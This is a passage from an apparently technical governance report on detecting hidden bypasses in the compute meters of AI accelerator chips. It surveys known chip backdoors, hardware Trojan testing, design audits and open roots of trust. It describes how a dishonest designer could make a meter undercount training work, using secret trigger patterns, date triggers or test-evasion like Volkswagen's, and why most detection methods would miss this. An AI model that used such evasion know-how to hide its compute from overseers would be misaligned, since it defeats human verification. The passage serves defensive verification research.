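Microsemi said there was "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security", according to eeNews Europe's *Microsemi tackles FPGA security worries*. The company said the internal test facility was disabled in all shipped devices, and that once a customer had programmed a chip, only that customer's passcode could open the facility. It also said it could not verify the claims because the researchers had not contacted it, according to New Electronics' *Microsemi reacts to ProASIC3 fpga backdoor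 claim*.

The researchers replied that the passcode protected the facility only if the customer also programmed a special fuse, and that Actel hadn't told customers this. *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) reproduces both statements. Some months later, Skorobogatov wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that he and his colleagues had reviewed the findings with Microsemi, which confirmed that they had found the factory test interface.

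It seems clear from this that engineers built the function on purpose, but less clear whether they meant anyone to use it against customers. A company can have legitimate reasons to put a strong lock on a factory test mode, and it would be careless to leave traces of a backdoor it wanted to hide in software it gives away. Errata Security (2012), a security blog, suggested that both sides might be right, because the chip could have several levels of security, with a default key for one of them that customers didn't realise existed.

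That would explain the denial, but customers would still have been wrong to believe that nobody could read out their circuits. Skorobogatov and Woods say in their slides that an outsider who studies a chip as a black box can't tell whether a hidden function is a Trojan, a backdoor or an undocumented test feature. Their paper's confident conclusion about intent is hard to reconcile with that.

After a draft abstract became public by accident in May 2012, early news stories blamed Chinese manufacturers for putting a backdoor into an American chip. Skorobogatov denies having said so, but the misreading was easy to make because a letter he had sent to government officials described the chip as "manufactured in China" and the backdoor as "inserted by the manufacturer". A researcher whom Schneier quotes thought it highly improbable that a factory had added such a complicated function to another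 company's design. He considered it more feasible for a factory to flip a single bit and reactivate something that the designer had built in and turned off. If he is right, a verifier who finds an elaborate hidden function should suspect the designer, or a supplier of ready-made circuits, before the foundry.

The Fudan case is more puzzling because some NXP and Infineon cards have the same key, which Teuwen leaves unexplained. Fudan applied for a patent in 2001 that appears to describe MIFARE Classic's secret protocol, seven years before outsiders published a reconstruction of it, so the company evidently knew a good deal about NXP's design. It might have copied the function along with the rest of the design, or all three companies might have taken it from a common source. But the 2020 chip has a new key, so somebody at Fudan presumably knew about the function by then and decided to keep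 it, perhaps for testing or some other purpose.

BGR's *Most Sophisticated iPhone Attack Ever Used A Hidden Hardware Feature To Backdoor* quotes Kaspersky's guess that Apple's engineers or the factory probably intended the Apple registers for debugging or testing, or that somebody included them by mistake. Kaspersky had "no idea" how the attackers had learned to use the feature. It says it informed Apple, which then took measures against the feature. The attackers may have had inside knowledge or may have worked it out for themselves. Inside knowledge would suggest a leak from Apple or a supplier, but neither explanation would show that Apple had built the feature for the attackers.

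The C3's second core was only partly secret. In the processor's datasheet, VIA mentioned an alternative set of instructions, intended for testing and special uses, and invited customers with a good reason to ask for details. A verifier who read this closely would have known to ask about the instructions. But VIA did not explain in the datasheet what they could do, so the mention fell far short of disclosure.

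### NVIDIA and China's regulator

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain possible backdoors in the H20, an accelerator NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator was concerned that the chip might report its location or let somebody shut it down remotely, though no such function had been found. Such a function would work against the chip's owner, whereas a bypass in a meter would help the owner, but both raise much the same problem of evidence.

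The regulator was suspicious of the H20 because American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and because unnamed American experts had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. These were reasons to ask questions but not evidence about the H20 itself, and the regulator's announcement identified no circuit, firmware function or test result.

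NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that they had no kill switches or spyware either, and argued that building them in would be a gift to hackers. That is a good argument against backdoors, but a company that had installed one could also make it. China and NVIDIA each had a commercial interest in being believed, since China was promoting its own accelerators and NVIDIA wanted to keep selling there.

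One demonstration could have settled the matter in the regulator's favour. Chinese companies had bought many H20s, so the regulator's engineers could have taken one, triggered the alleged hidden function and given an independent laboratory enough information to repeat the result on another chip. Teuwen did this for the Fudan cards by publishing tools that let owners check their own cards. An accuser who has the chips but doesn't produce such a demonstration has a weak case, although the function might still be there.

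NVIDIA had no equivalent way to clear itself. If it had opened the H20's design files, the regulator would still have had to check whether they were complete, whether the silicon matched them and whether later firmware could change the chip's behaviour. The regulator could have gathered partial evidence by running H20s on an isolated network for several months and recording all outgoing traffic. Finding none would have ruled out constant location reports, but not a function triggered by a command or a date. A tracking feature that NVIDIA announces and the owner chooses to install, like Fleet Intelligence, raises none of these difficulties.

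### The cases nobody has found

A list of hidden functions can include only those that somebody discovered and made public, so it is very weak evidence of how common they are. If each hidden function had a 5 per cent chance of discovery each year, about 40 per cent would be discovered within ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and four discoveries would suggest a total of about ten. If the yearly chance were 0.1 per cent, the same four discoveries would suggest a total of about 400, and nobody knows which estimate is closer to the truth.

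The people who found these backdoors offer little reassurance about other chips. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker Finds Hidden 'God Mode' on Old x86 CPUs* reports that Domas knew of the backdoor he found only on C3 chips made in 2003, but it also quotes him on "black boxes that we're trusting" with no way to look inside. Quarkslab recommends replacing MIFARE Classic with something more robust, but says it can't guarantee that the alternatives have no hardware backdoors.

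The delays in the table, which run from four to 15 years, are also too short to be typical, because the table leaves out functions that nobody has found yet. Some of those may be older than the one in the C3.

Two other biases make the list look worse than it should. If an internal reviewer finds a hidden function before the chip goes on sale, the company can remove it without telling anyone, so the lack of public cases doesn't prove that pre-sale audits fail. Researchers also get more attention for reporting a backdoor than a forgotten test mode, and Schneier was right to put "(Maybe)" in his headline.

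The most serious bias for governance meters is in the kind of hidden function that people find. All four functions gave whoever used them something conspicuous, such as a secret circuit, a copied hotel key or control of a phone. Criminals and spies want those things, so security researchers look for them and can tell when they have found one. A bypass in a meter takes nothing from the chip's user, so hardly anyone except the verifier would have a reason to look for it.

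The chips in the four cases were also easy to obtain. Teuwen ordered his cards from an online marketplace, and the ProASIC3 researchers chose their target partly because anyone could buy one. By contrast, a leading accelerator can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and Google keeps most of its TPUs in its own data centres. A verifier would probably need an agreement with the designer to get a chip to test.

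## Testing finished chips without a trusted reference

Suppose the designer of the toy meter hands over a few hundred finished chips but no design files. The verifier can feed the chips any data, read their counters, time them and measure the power they draw. These tests leave the chips intact and reveal few trade secrets, so a designer might agree to them fairly readily. Researchers have developed many such tests, but mostly for customers who can obtain a trusted chip to compare with the suspect ones.

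### Why most tests need an honest chip

A power reading of 412 watts, or a delay of 1.3 nanoseconds along one wire, helps a tester only if they know what a chip without a bypass would give. A golden reference supplies that value.

Tehranipoor and Koushanfar (2010), in *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection*, describe two ways of getting a golden chip, meaning one trusted as a reference. Engineers can take apart a few chips from a batch and check their circuits. They can also run the same tests on several randomly chosen dies and accept them all as unaltered if the results agree, but this depends on the attacker having altered only some of the chips. Neither method works if the designer put the bypass in the layout, because every chip would contain it, including the one used as the reference.

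Ordinary factory tests don't help much either. They check for manufacturing defects, such as a wire stuck at 0. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar point out that even tests covering 100 per cent of such defects don't guarantee that a chip is free of Trojans. Engineers also generate these tests from the netlist, so if the designer put a bypass in it, a pass might even confirm that the factory had made the bypass correctly.

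Comparing chips with one another can still help show whether every deployed chip is like those the verifier examined, but not whether the design they share contains a bypass. If the designer altered a third of the dies and left the rest unaltered, the two groups might give different readings.

### Guessing the trigger

The simplest approach is functional testing, also called logic testing, in which the tester supplies inputs and checks the outputs. For the toy meter, the verifier would send in a 64-bit pattern, run a matrix operation and see whether the counter had advanced. A random pattern has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of matching the secret one. At a billion patterns a second, trying all of them would take about 585 years, and a year of testing would have a 0.17 per cent chance of finding the secret pattern.

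The verifier could speed this up by splitting the patterns across more chips. Ten thousand chips would finish in three weeks. But a designer could use a trigger longer than 64 bits. Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits containing Trojans, includes one called AES-T1000, which leaks an encryption key when it receives a particular input. *Design for Assurance* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts the chance of a random input triggering it at 1 in 2¹²⁸. The same ten thousand chips would need about 10¹⁸ years to try every possible input.

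Applying the right input once may not expose a Trojan. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, by Jin and Makris, describes a Trojan with a small counter that delays the payload until a rare event has happened many times. With a 20-bit counter, the event would have to occur about a million times, so a tester who happened to cause it once would notice nothing.

### Aiming tests at rarely active signals

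Random testing is inefficient because it mostly exercises parts of the circuit that switch often anyway. Some wires in a chip are nearly always 0 or nearly always 1, and an attacker who wants a trigger to stay dormant has good reason to connect it to several of them. Test generation is the search for inputs that set these wires to their rare values.

Hidden triggers are hard to find by testing. A circuit with 150 rarely active signals offers about 20 million ways to choose four of them for a trigger (Gohil, Patnaik and colleagues, 2022, *DETERRENT*). If each signal is active a tenth of the time, independently, random inputs set off a four-signal trigger once in 10,000 tries on average and a 12-signal trigger once in a trillion.

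One input can set many signals to their rare values at once and so cover thousands of combinations. The method therefore looks for large groups of signals that can all take their rare values together. It first works out which pairs of signals can do so. A program then learns by trial and error to assemble the largest groups it can, and a logic solver finds an input for each group that sets all its signals to their rare values.

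Gohil and colleagues tested the method on eight standard research circuits, inserting 100 random Trojans with four-signal triggers into each. Depending on the circuit, their inputs set off between 80 and 100 per cent of the triggers. The largest circuit was a small MIPS processor with 23,511 gates. The method set off 97 per cent of its triggers with 1,304 inputs, whereas 25,000 random inputs set off none. The Trojans did not come from Trust-Hub. *FuCE* (2021) lists several test-generation methods that other researchers have tried on Trust-Hub, and each method had a golden model available.

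Gohil and colleagues also need a golden reference, because they generate the inputs from a netlist they know is free of Trojans. They assume "full scan access" as well, meaning the tester can set and read the chip's internal storage cells directly. On a finished accelerator, the verifier would have to ask the designer to open that test mode. Existing test-generation methods also don't scale to large designs, according to Jayasena and Mishra's *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*, and the H100 has 80 billion transistors.

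The toy trigger would probably defeat such a method even on a small chip. It monitors 64 ordinary data bits, each of which is 1 about half the time, so no single bit looks suspicious even though the combination is rare. Jin and Makris objected to early work on rare inputs for much the same reason. They were unconvinced by the assumption that attackers will use only the rarest events.

### Fingerprints from power and timing

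Even a dormant trigger has to monitor wires for its pattern, which uses a little power and adds a small electrical load to those wires. Physical effects like these, including heat and electromagnetic emissions, are called side channels. By measuring them, a tester has some chance of detecting a Trojan without activating it.

Agrawal and colleagues were the first to use side channels this way, in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). In their method, engineers apply the same random inputs to the chips in a batch and measure each chip's power consumption. They then take a few of the chips apart to confirm that they contain no Trojans, and use those chips' readings as the fingerprint for the whole chip family. Any other chip whose readings don't fit the fingerprint is suspect.

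Repeating a measurement averages out instrument noise but not process variation, the small random differences between transistors that make two Trojan-free chips draw slightly different amounts of power. Agrawal and colleagues used statistical techniques to look for a Trojan's contribution within that variation, and in simulations they detected Trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the main circuit. Jin and Makris report that the main circuits performed RSA encryption and that the smallest Trojan took up 0.01 per cent of the area. Agrawal and colleagues warned that detecting still smaller Trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to how companies design chips. Eight years later, *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) still gave three to four orders of magnitude as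 the typical limit.

For an H100, 0.01 per cent is eight million transistors. The toy bypass might need a thousand, or one in 80 million, so it is about 8,000 times too small. If power were proportional to the number of transistors, the bypass would draw about 9 microwatts of the chip's 700 watts. Two chips without the bypass whose power draw differed by only 1 per cent would differ by seven watts, or 800,000 times as much. These figures are rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

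The tester can improve the odds by measuring smaller areas. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe methods that record the current at several power connections separately, so that a Trojan has to stand out only from the circuitry near it. If the H100 were divided into a thousand regions, the toy bypass would make up one part in 80,000 of its region, which is still only an eighth of the limit.

Timing is more promising, because a single extra gate can noticeably slow one signal however large the rest of the chip is. Jin and Makris simulated a small encryption circuit equivalent to 3,147 gates and recorded 10,432 delays for each chip. They compared 990 Trojan-free chips with 800 that contained Trojans, allowing the timing parameters to vary by 7.5 per cent in either direction. The method detected every Trojan that altered a signal, although these Trojans took up only four gates. It worked less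 well on a Trojan counter that only monitored a signal, and they concluded that detecting such Trojans needed further work.

The toy bypass alters the signal that advances the meter's counter, so it might be detectable as a slight delay in that signal, but only if the verifier knows when the signal should arrive. Jin and Makris knew this because they had the circuit without the Trojan. The designer's chips would all contain the bypass and have the same delay, so comparing them with each other would not reveal it.

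### Methods that do without a reference

Researchers have long wanted to test chips without a golden chip, since customers often can't get one. *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) describes self-referencing, which compares measurements of a chip with other measurements of the same chip. An accelerator has many identical blocks, so a circuit hidden in one of them might stand out. But if the designer put the same bypass in every block, there would be no difference to find. Other methods replace the golden chip with a prediction. *LASCA* (2020) mentions one that relied on a trusted simulation model, but here the designer would have to supply the model.

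Some of the newest work uses machine learning and needs neither a reference chip nor a reference model. In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) held a probe over a programmable chip running an encryption circuit and recorded its electromagnetic emissions. They turned each recording into an image of how its frequencies changed over time, used an image-recognition network to extract the main features, and sorted the results into clusters statistically. The chip passes if all the recordings fall into one cluster. A second, well-separated cluster suggests that the chip has two ways of behaving.

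One of Tahghigh and Salmani's four Trojans, adapted from Trust-Hub, began leaking the key when inputs 500 to 503 arrived in order. Over a run of 1,000 inputs, the recordings before and after that point formed two distinct clusters. This method improves on comparing chips with one another, because it could work even if every chip had the same Trojan. But the researchers knew the trigger and set it off during the measurements. A verifier who didn't know the toy pattern would record only the meter's normal behaviour, get one cluster and pass the chip.

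Even a Trojan that fired occasionally might escape detection. A triggered Trojan is expected to be active in perhaps 2 to 5 per cent of recordings, but the decision rule treats a chip as suspicious only if anomalous behaviour makes up at least 20 per cent. *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) and *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection* (2026) deal instead with Trojans that are always active. If such a Trojan makes a meter undercount permanently, checking the count is an easier way to catch it.

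Other learned detectors examine netlists, so only a verifier with some of the design files could use them. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, show that these detectors can do much worse on unfamiliar circuits. They trained detectors on 16 Trust-Hub netlists containing 49,124 gates, of which 340 belonged to Trojans. Many of these netlists are near-copies, with the same host circuit but a different Trojan. When near-copies could appear in both the training and the test data, one detector had an F1 score of 0.914, on a scale from 0 to 1 where missed Trojan gates and false alarms lower the score. On host circuits it had never seen, its score fell to 0.460.

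On those unfamiliar circuits, it found only 39 per cent of the Trojan gates and wrongly flagged about three in every thousand normal gates. At that rate, a netlist of ten million gates would produce about 30,000 false alarms. Xiao and colleagues caution that five families of host circuit are too few for general conclusions, and that they tested no industrial designs. An accelerator from a company that has never released a netlist would be less familiar than any circuit in their test.

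### What the Trust-Hub Trojans leave out

The strength of most of this evidence depends on how closely test Trojans resemble real ones. Opinions differ on whether those in the Trust-Hub collection are realistic. *Reusing Verification Assertions as Security Checkers for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) accepts them as representative because they are small and rarely triggered. *ATTRITION* (2022) objects that their triggers use randomly selected rare signals, whereas a real attacker would choose signals to evade detection. It also reports that the collection was last updated in 2017. Hu and colleagues consider the triggers simple, typically a timer or a specific input that switches on one easily identified signal.

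Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, proposes that an effective benchmark Trojan must be correct, malicious, stealthy and persistent. These requirements are sensible, but they don't cover who made the host circuit, the difference that matters most here. A Trust-Hub benchmark is an ordinary circuit, such as an encryption core or a serial port, with a Trojan added later. As far as their descriptions show, none of the benchmarks used in these studies contains a Trojan that the circuit's own designer planned from the start, and none has a meter that undercounts.

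A designer has more freedom than someone adding a Trojan to another person's work. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar report an experiment in which researchers merged a Trojan's internal states with those of the host circuit before generating the gates, so an engineer could not remove any of the Trojan without breaking the circuit. A dishonest designer could do something similar, and a detector trained to find additions might miss the Trojan because it is not a separate part of the circuit.

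The public benchmarks are also hand-crafted and much smaller than industrial chips, according to *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026). The researchers instead generate Trojan-like patterns in large netlists to test detection tools, partly because releasing malicious source code would carry risks. This should give a fairer idea of how the tools perform on large chips, but the patterns are still additions to somebody else's design.

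### Running jobs of known size

Unlike most circuits, a meter can be tested without an honest chip for comparison, because the verifier can calculate the correct reading in advance from the agreed counting rule. The verifier reads the counter, runs a job that multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, and reads the counter again. The toy meter should have advanced by exactly 16,777,216. On an accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the job takes about a third of a millisecond, so the verifier could run thousands of variations on every chip, including those already in a data centre.

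The verifier's prediction should allow for padding. Matrices of 4,100 × 4,100 don't divide evenly into 16 × 16 blocks, so software would normally pad them with zeros to 4,112 × 4,112. The counter should then advance by 257³, or 16,974,593, and the implied total would be 0.9 per cent more than the job needs. The designer's software might divide the work in an unexpected way, so the verifier should write the low-level instructions itself or at least inspect them. It should also avoid reading the counter through the designer's firmware if it can.

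A thorough set of jobs would cover every number format and many matrix shapes. It would also include several programs running at once, restarts, power-saving modes and runs long enough to show what happens when the counter reaches its maximum. The verifier should also time the jobs, because a chip that finishes sooner than its documented circuits allow must have undocumented ones.

These tests would catch a meter that always undercounts 8-bit operations, or one whose counter receives signals from only half of the matrix units. They would also catch many honest mistakes. Hu and colleagues exclude always-on Trojans from their study because routine testing should expose them, but here the verifier has to do that testing itself.

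The verifier can run a smaller test of the same kind on attestation. The designer signs a harmlessly modified copy of the firmware, the verifier loads it, and the chip should report a different digest. A correct digest shows that the chip reported that firmware accurately on that occasion.

Passing a large number of random tests is strong evidence that the meter counts correctly on jobs like those tested. If the verifier picks a million jobs at random from a large collection and the count is right every time, it can be 95 per cent confident that the meter miscounts no more than about three in a million of the jobs in that collection, because a higher error rate would probably have shown up. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate is three divided by the number of tests.

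But a developer doesn't pick its training jobs at random, and one that knew the toy pattern could send it before every job it wanted to hide. The bypass could also activate on a set date or after a month of continuous use. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars worked in a similar way. It detected the official emissions test and applied the full pollution controls only during the test. Independent researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions on the road.

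The nearest equivalent for a meter is to test it on real work. The verifier could choose a past hour of training at random, obtain the program, data and firmware from the operator, and run them again on a chip in its own custody. If the secret pattern were in the data, the counter would stop during the replay and the reading would be too low. The operator could remove the pattern before handing over the data, so the verifier would have to check that the replay produced the same intermediate results as the original. The test would also miss a trigger that depended on the date or on a signal from elsewhere in the data centre.

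Known jobs can help with those cases indirectly. They show how much energy the chip uses for each operation it counts, which makes a comparison with its electricity use more precise. A chip that draws 700 watts while doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second uses 1.75 joules per trillion operations. If the verifier's own electricity meters later showed 3.5 joules for every trillion operations the chip reported, half of the work might be missing from the count. Honestly reported jobs also vary in energy per operation, because moving data takes energy too. If this figure normally varied by 20 per cent, a developer could hide a tenth of its work without standing out, but that would only let it train with 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations while reporting 10²⁵.

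## Reviewing the design: audits and automated searches

Testing chips gives almost no chance of finding the secret pattern that stops the toy counter. An auditor with the design files has a large advantage over a tester who has only the chips, because the bypass is visible in the RTL, but the designer decides which files to hand over.

### What an auditor would need to see

For the toy meter, an auditor might ask for the following:

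| Item | What the auditor could check with it |
|---|---|
| Specification | Whether every arithmetic circuit and number format has a counting rule |
| RTL, including licensed blocks | Which signals can stop, reset or skip the counter |
| Verification plan and results | Which behaviours the designer's engineers tested, and which they left out |
| Boot code and other firmware | Which programs can change the counter or the report that the chip signs |
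| Fuse map | Which test modes each fuse closes, and who sets it |
| Signing process | Who can approve new firmware, and where the keys are |

The verification plan lists the behaviours that the designer's engineers mean to test. Their test results usually include a record of code that no test exercised, and auditors could sensibly start reading there. Licensed blocks may need separate agreements, because suppliers often deliver them encrypted and the designer may never have seen the source code.

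Such audits usually protect secrets with a reading room, where auditors work on computers with no outside connection and take away only agreed notes. Britain had a similar arrangement for Huawei's telecoms equipment. From 2010, security-cleared staff at a Huawei-funded centre in Banbury examined the company's source code, and a board that included British officials later oversaw their work. By 2018 the board could offer only limited assurance, partly because the staff had trouble confirming that British networks were running the code they had read.

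Baker and colleagues suggest that technology could protect the secrets instead. The auditor's software would search the files on a computer that hid them from the auditor and revealed only the results. They point out that this is secure only if the verifier already has other reasons to trust that computer, so a Google chip would be a poor choice for an audit of Google chips. They also argue that disclosure may harm designers less than it appears, because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs and customers may value a product that outsiders have checked. Designers may not find the point about theft very persuasive, since a theft by one rival is no reason to show the files to others.

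### Checking that nothing is missing

The best way to check that the files are complete is to build the design from them. The auditor runs the RTL through the conversion software, which stops with an error if the code refers to a missing block. The auditor can then compare the resulting netlist with the one the designer used for the layout and ask about any gates that appear only in the designer's version.

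The two netlists are unlikely to match gate for gate. Baker and colleagues warn that the software can produce different results from the same input. A separate program can prove mathematically whether the two netlists behave identically. Baker and colleagues also warn that modern design work can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single chip. The auditor could greatly reduce the computing needed by rebuilding only the meter, the root of trust and the circuits around them.

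The auditor should also use its own copy of the conversion software. Waksman does not assume that such software is trustworthy, because a corrupted version could add a backdoor by itself. He accepts that the usual trust in it may well be justified, because only a few such programs are in common use and they are old and widespread.

A successful rebuild shows that the files are enough to make a chip, but the designer could still have sent the foundry different ones. Records that are harder to fake would help, such as the full history of code changes, bug reports and correspondence with the foundry. Designing a chip normally produces thousands of dated entries by many people. A designer who showed auditors a second, clean set of files would have to invent a history for it or explain why the history was missing, and engineers interviewed separately might give different accounts.

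The auditor can also compare the files with each other. To find something like Apple's hidden registers, the auditor could list every software-accessible register in the RTL, then cross off those that appear in the documents or the firmware. Some of the remaining registers would have innocent explanations, but the designer would have to supply them.

### Firmware, fuses and debug modes

The same circuits can behave differently depending on the firmware and fuse settings. The earliest start-up code is usually built permanently into the chip. A thorough review of it therefore stays valid for the chip's life, but nobody can repair a flaw found later, as Apple has learned with some of its phones. Other firmware can change at any time, so the auditor has to review each update before the verifier accepts it. The auditor would compile the reviewed source code and check that the result has the same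 digest as the file the designer signed.

A small program is much easier to audit thoroughly than a large one. Baker and colleagues note that Linux has millions of lines of code, and that people found more than a thousand security vulnerabilities in it in recent years despite decades of expert scrutiny. Some hypervisors, the programs that keep several users of one computer apart, have only tens of thousands of lines. A security expert told Baker and colleagues that such a hypervisor would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. This is a good reason to let only a small, separate piece of a meter's firmware access the counter.

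For each fuse, the auditor needs to know what it does, how it should be set on a delivered chip and whether anything can override it. A full fuse map would have prevented much of the argument over the ProASIC3's passcode.

Debug modes need a similar list. The auditor would search the toy meter's RTL for every circuit that can write to the stored total, and record the conditions that allow each one to do so. If the factory test mode is on the list, the designer has to show which fuse disables it. Firmware is a weak substitute for a fuse here. Some companies have tried to use firmware to stop anyone switching off secure boot, but according to Baker and colleagues, those attempts had exploitable flaws.

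### What existing schemes look for

Several schemes already let outsiders review security designs. The oldest is the Common Criteria, an international standard with seven assurance levels. A company that wants a certificate writes down the security claims for its product and pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate them. From the fourth level up, the laboratory sees at least some of the source code or circuit design, and the seventh level requires a formal, mathematical treatment of the design.

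A higher level means the laboratory examined the claims more thoroughly, but the company still chooses most of the claims. A chip could reach a high level for protecting its keys without anyone examining its meter. The standard includes checks on security at the company's sites, which help against a rogue employee. But the standard isn't designed to find something the company itself has concealed, and the laboratory depends on the company for most of its evidence.

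Certification can also miss ordinary flaws. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a component that stores keys and signs attestations, even though the module had a high security certification.

The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre equipment, started a scheme called S.A.F.E. in 2023. Approved security firms review the source code of a device's firmware and issue a short signed report that includes the firmware's digest. Buyers can then confirm that a device runs the reviewed version, and one review can serve many buyers. The reviewers mainly look for vulnerabilities that an outsider could exploit. They might recognise a backdoor in the code, but the vendor hires them and supplies the code, and the scheme treats the vendor as a partner. The scheme also concentrates on firmware,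 so reviews would probably not cover a bypass in the circuits.

For a developer's own accelerators, the closest published example is a review of Google's Private AI Compute, a service that runs Gemini models on TPUs for phone users and aims to keep their data hidden even from Google's staff. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) reports on the review, which the security company NCC Group carried out for Google over 100 person-days. NCC Group spent 21 days on the architecture of the whole system, of which the "Hardened TPU Platform" was one of several parts, 64 on selected software, cryptography and settings, and 15 on the public summary. The review covered source code for some of the software but not the TPU's RTL or layout.

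The reviewers found several flaws and rated the most notable ones as low risk. They concluded that the system gives strong protection against malicious insiders, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose the data if it decided to. They explained that whoever designs and builds the hardware can always add a hidden channel, and that users will have to trust the vendor for the foreseeable future. The reviewers did not look for a hidden circuit in the TPU.

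Google's own account is more favourable. It says an external auditor validated the system's design against "strict privacy and security guidelines", and it promises deeper independent verification in later versions. Google already publishes digests of the programs on its servers and plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. These steps would make it harder to change the software secretly, but they would not reveal a change to the circuits.

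### Open roots of trust and the decoy problem

OpenTitan and Caliptra publish their designs, so anyone can read the RTL, the firmware and the history of changes. OpenTitan is a complete open-source root of trust that Google helped to start and the British non-profit lowRISC manages. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded Caliptra, a root of trust for building into larger data-centre chips. Nobody has the job of looking for concealment by the contributors, but a suspicious government could assign its own engineers to do it without asking permission.

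Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest these projects as starting points for an internationally trusted design. They consider commercial security designs a weaker basis, because their designers usually plan for less capable attackers and hurry to release chips before their competitors. But they warn that even an open design could contain a subtle weakness that its readers don't recognise. Their examples are two American cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, which people have suspected the National Security Agency of deliberately weakening.

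Aarne and Petrie propose a detailed international review in which the designers have to justify every choice over the alternatives. An auditor could then object to a feature that lacked a good justification, without having to prove that it was harmful. This would work well for the toy meter, since counting doesn't require checking whether the incoming data matches a particular 64-bit number. It would be less effective against a flaw that looks like an ordinary timing mistake. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states that were still suspicious after the review could design the components together from the beginning.

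Even a flawless open design can be the kind of decoy that Baker and colleagues warn about, for instance if Google put a perfect copy of Caliptra in a TPU but let the TPU start without its approval. To rule this out, the auditor has to begin with the functions that the root of trust is supposed to control and work backwards. For the toy meter, the main questions would be:

- Can the chip's processors start before the root of trust has checked their firmware?
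- Can any other circuit use the key that signs the meter's reports?
- Does the total in the report come directly from the counter, or can something replace it on the way?
- Does the counter receive a signal from every matrix unit?

An open root of trust reduces the amount of proprietary code an auditor has to read. To check for bypasses, the auditor still needs access to the RTL for the rest of the chip, or at least for every connection between it and the root of trust. That RTL belongs to the designer and is usually secret.

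### What careful readers miss

If an engineer can carefully read 200 lines of RTL an hour, a million lines would take 5,000 hours, or 625 eight-hour days. At that speed, the 100 days of NCC Group's review would cover 160,000 lines. Limiting the audit to 50,000 lines for the meter and the logic around it would cut the reading time to about 31 days, but the audit could miss a bypass elsewhere in the design.

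Chip companies miss many mistakes in their own designs. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for confidential computing and hardware roots of trust. That count doesn't show what share of vulnerabilities a reviewer would find, because the number that remain is unknown. Hardware-security academics also told Baker and colleagues that companies seldom ask leading outside laboratories to stress-test their products.

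At Hack@DAC, a contest that began in 2018, teams look for security bugs that the organisers have put into an open-source chip design. Because the organisers know how many bugs they planted, they can calculate what share the teams find. HardFails, a study by the organisers, found that standard tools had particular trouble with bugs whose effects cross from one module to another, or that depend on how hardware and software interact. A bypass in a meter could easily be either type, since the matrix unit, the counter and the firmware would probably be in different modules with different authors.

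Contest results may overstate how well reviewers would do in a real audit. Contest teams know that there is something to find, and they can move on from a module once they have found its bug. An auditor of an honest accelerator could read for months and find nothing, which makes it hard to stay suspicious. The verifier could test auditors by planting several harmless bypasses in a copy of the design files, without telling them, and counting how many they report. If they found nine of ten, the verifier would have some idea of how likely they were to miss a real bypass, provided that a dishonest designer had hidden it no better.

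### Searching for circuits that rarely matter

Software can search far more RTL than people can read. Three well-known search methods rely on the fact that a circuit with an obscure trigger does almost nothing most of the time. All three work on the design files and, unlike most tests of finished chips, need no golden reference.

Hicks and colleagues introduced the first, unused-circuit identification, in 2010. As Waksman explains it, the method runs a set of tests in simulation and looks for pairs of connected wires that had the same value throughout. The logic between such wires had no effect during the tests and might be malicious. In the toy meter, the bypass sits between the wire that signals that a matrix operation has finished and the wire that tells the counter to advance. Unless a test happens to contain the secret pattern, these two wires always have the same value, and the method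 flags the bypass.

This method's weakness is that it depends on the tests. Incomplete tests make a lot of legitimate logic look unused, which causes many false alarms. According to Waksman, a dishonest supplier could also adjust its tests to make a malicious circuit look used. A verifier would therefore have to write its own tests.

FANCI (2013) is designed to work without a test suite. It measures how much influence one wire has on another, called the control value. The control value of an input on an output is the fraction of all possible settings of the other inputs for which flipping that input changes the output. For an AND gate with two inputs, flipping one input changes the output only when the other is 1, so the control value is one half. In an ordinary circuit that selects one of four data inputs, each data input has a control value of one quarter.

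The toy bypass contains a comparator whose output is 1 only when all 64 data bits match the secret pattern. Flipping one bit changes the output only if the other 63 bits already match. Those 63 bits have 2⁶³ possible settings and only one matches, so each of the 64 inputs has a control value of 1/2⁶³, or about 10⁻¹⁹.

FANCI can't try 2⁶³ settings, so it normally takes a random sample of 32,768. The chance that the sample includes the one that matters is about 1 in 280 trillion. FANCI therefore records a control value of zero for all 64 inputs and flags the comparator's output as suspicious. Random sampling works much better here than in a search for the pattern itself, because a sample that misses the pattern still produces the low estimate that FANCI flags.

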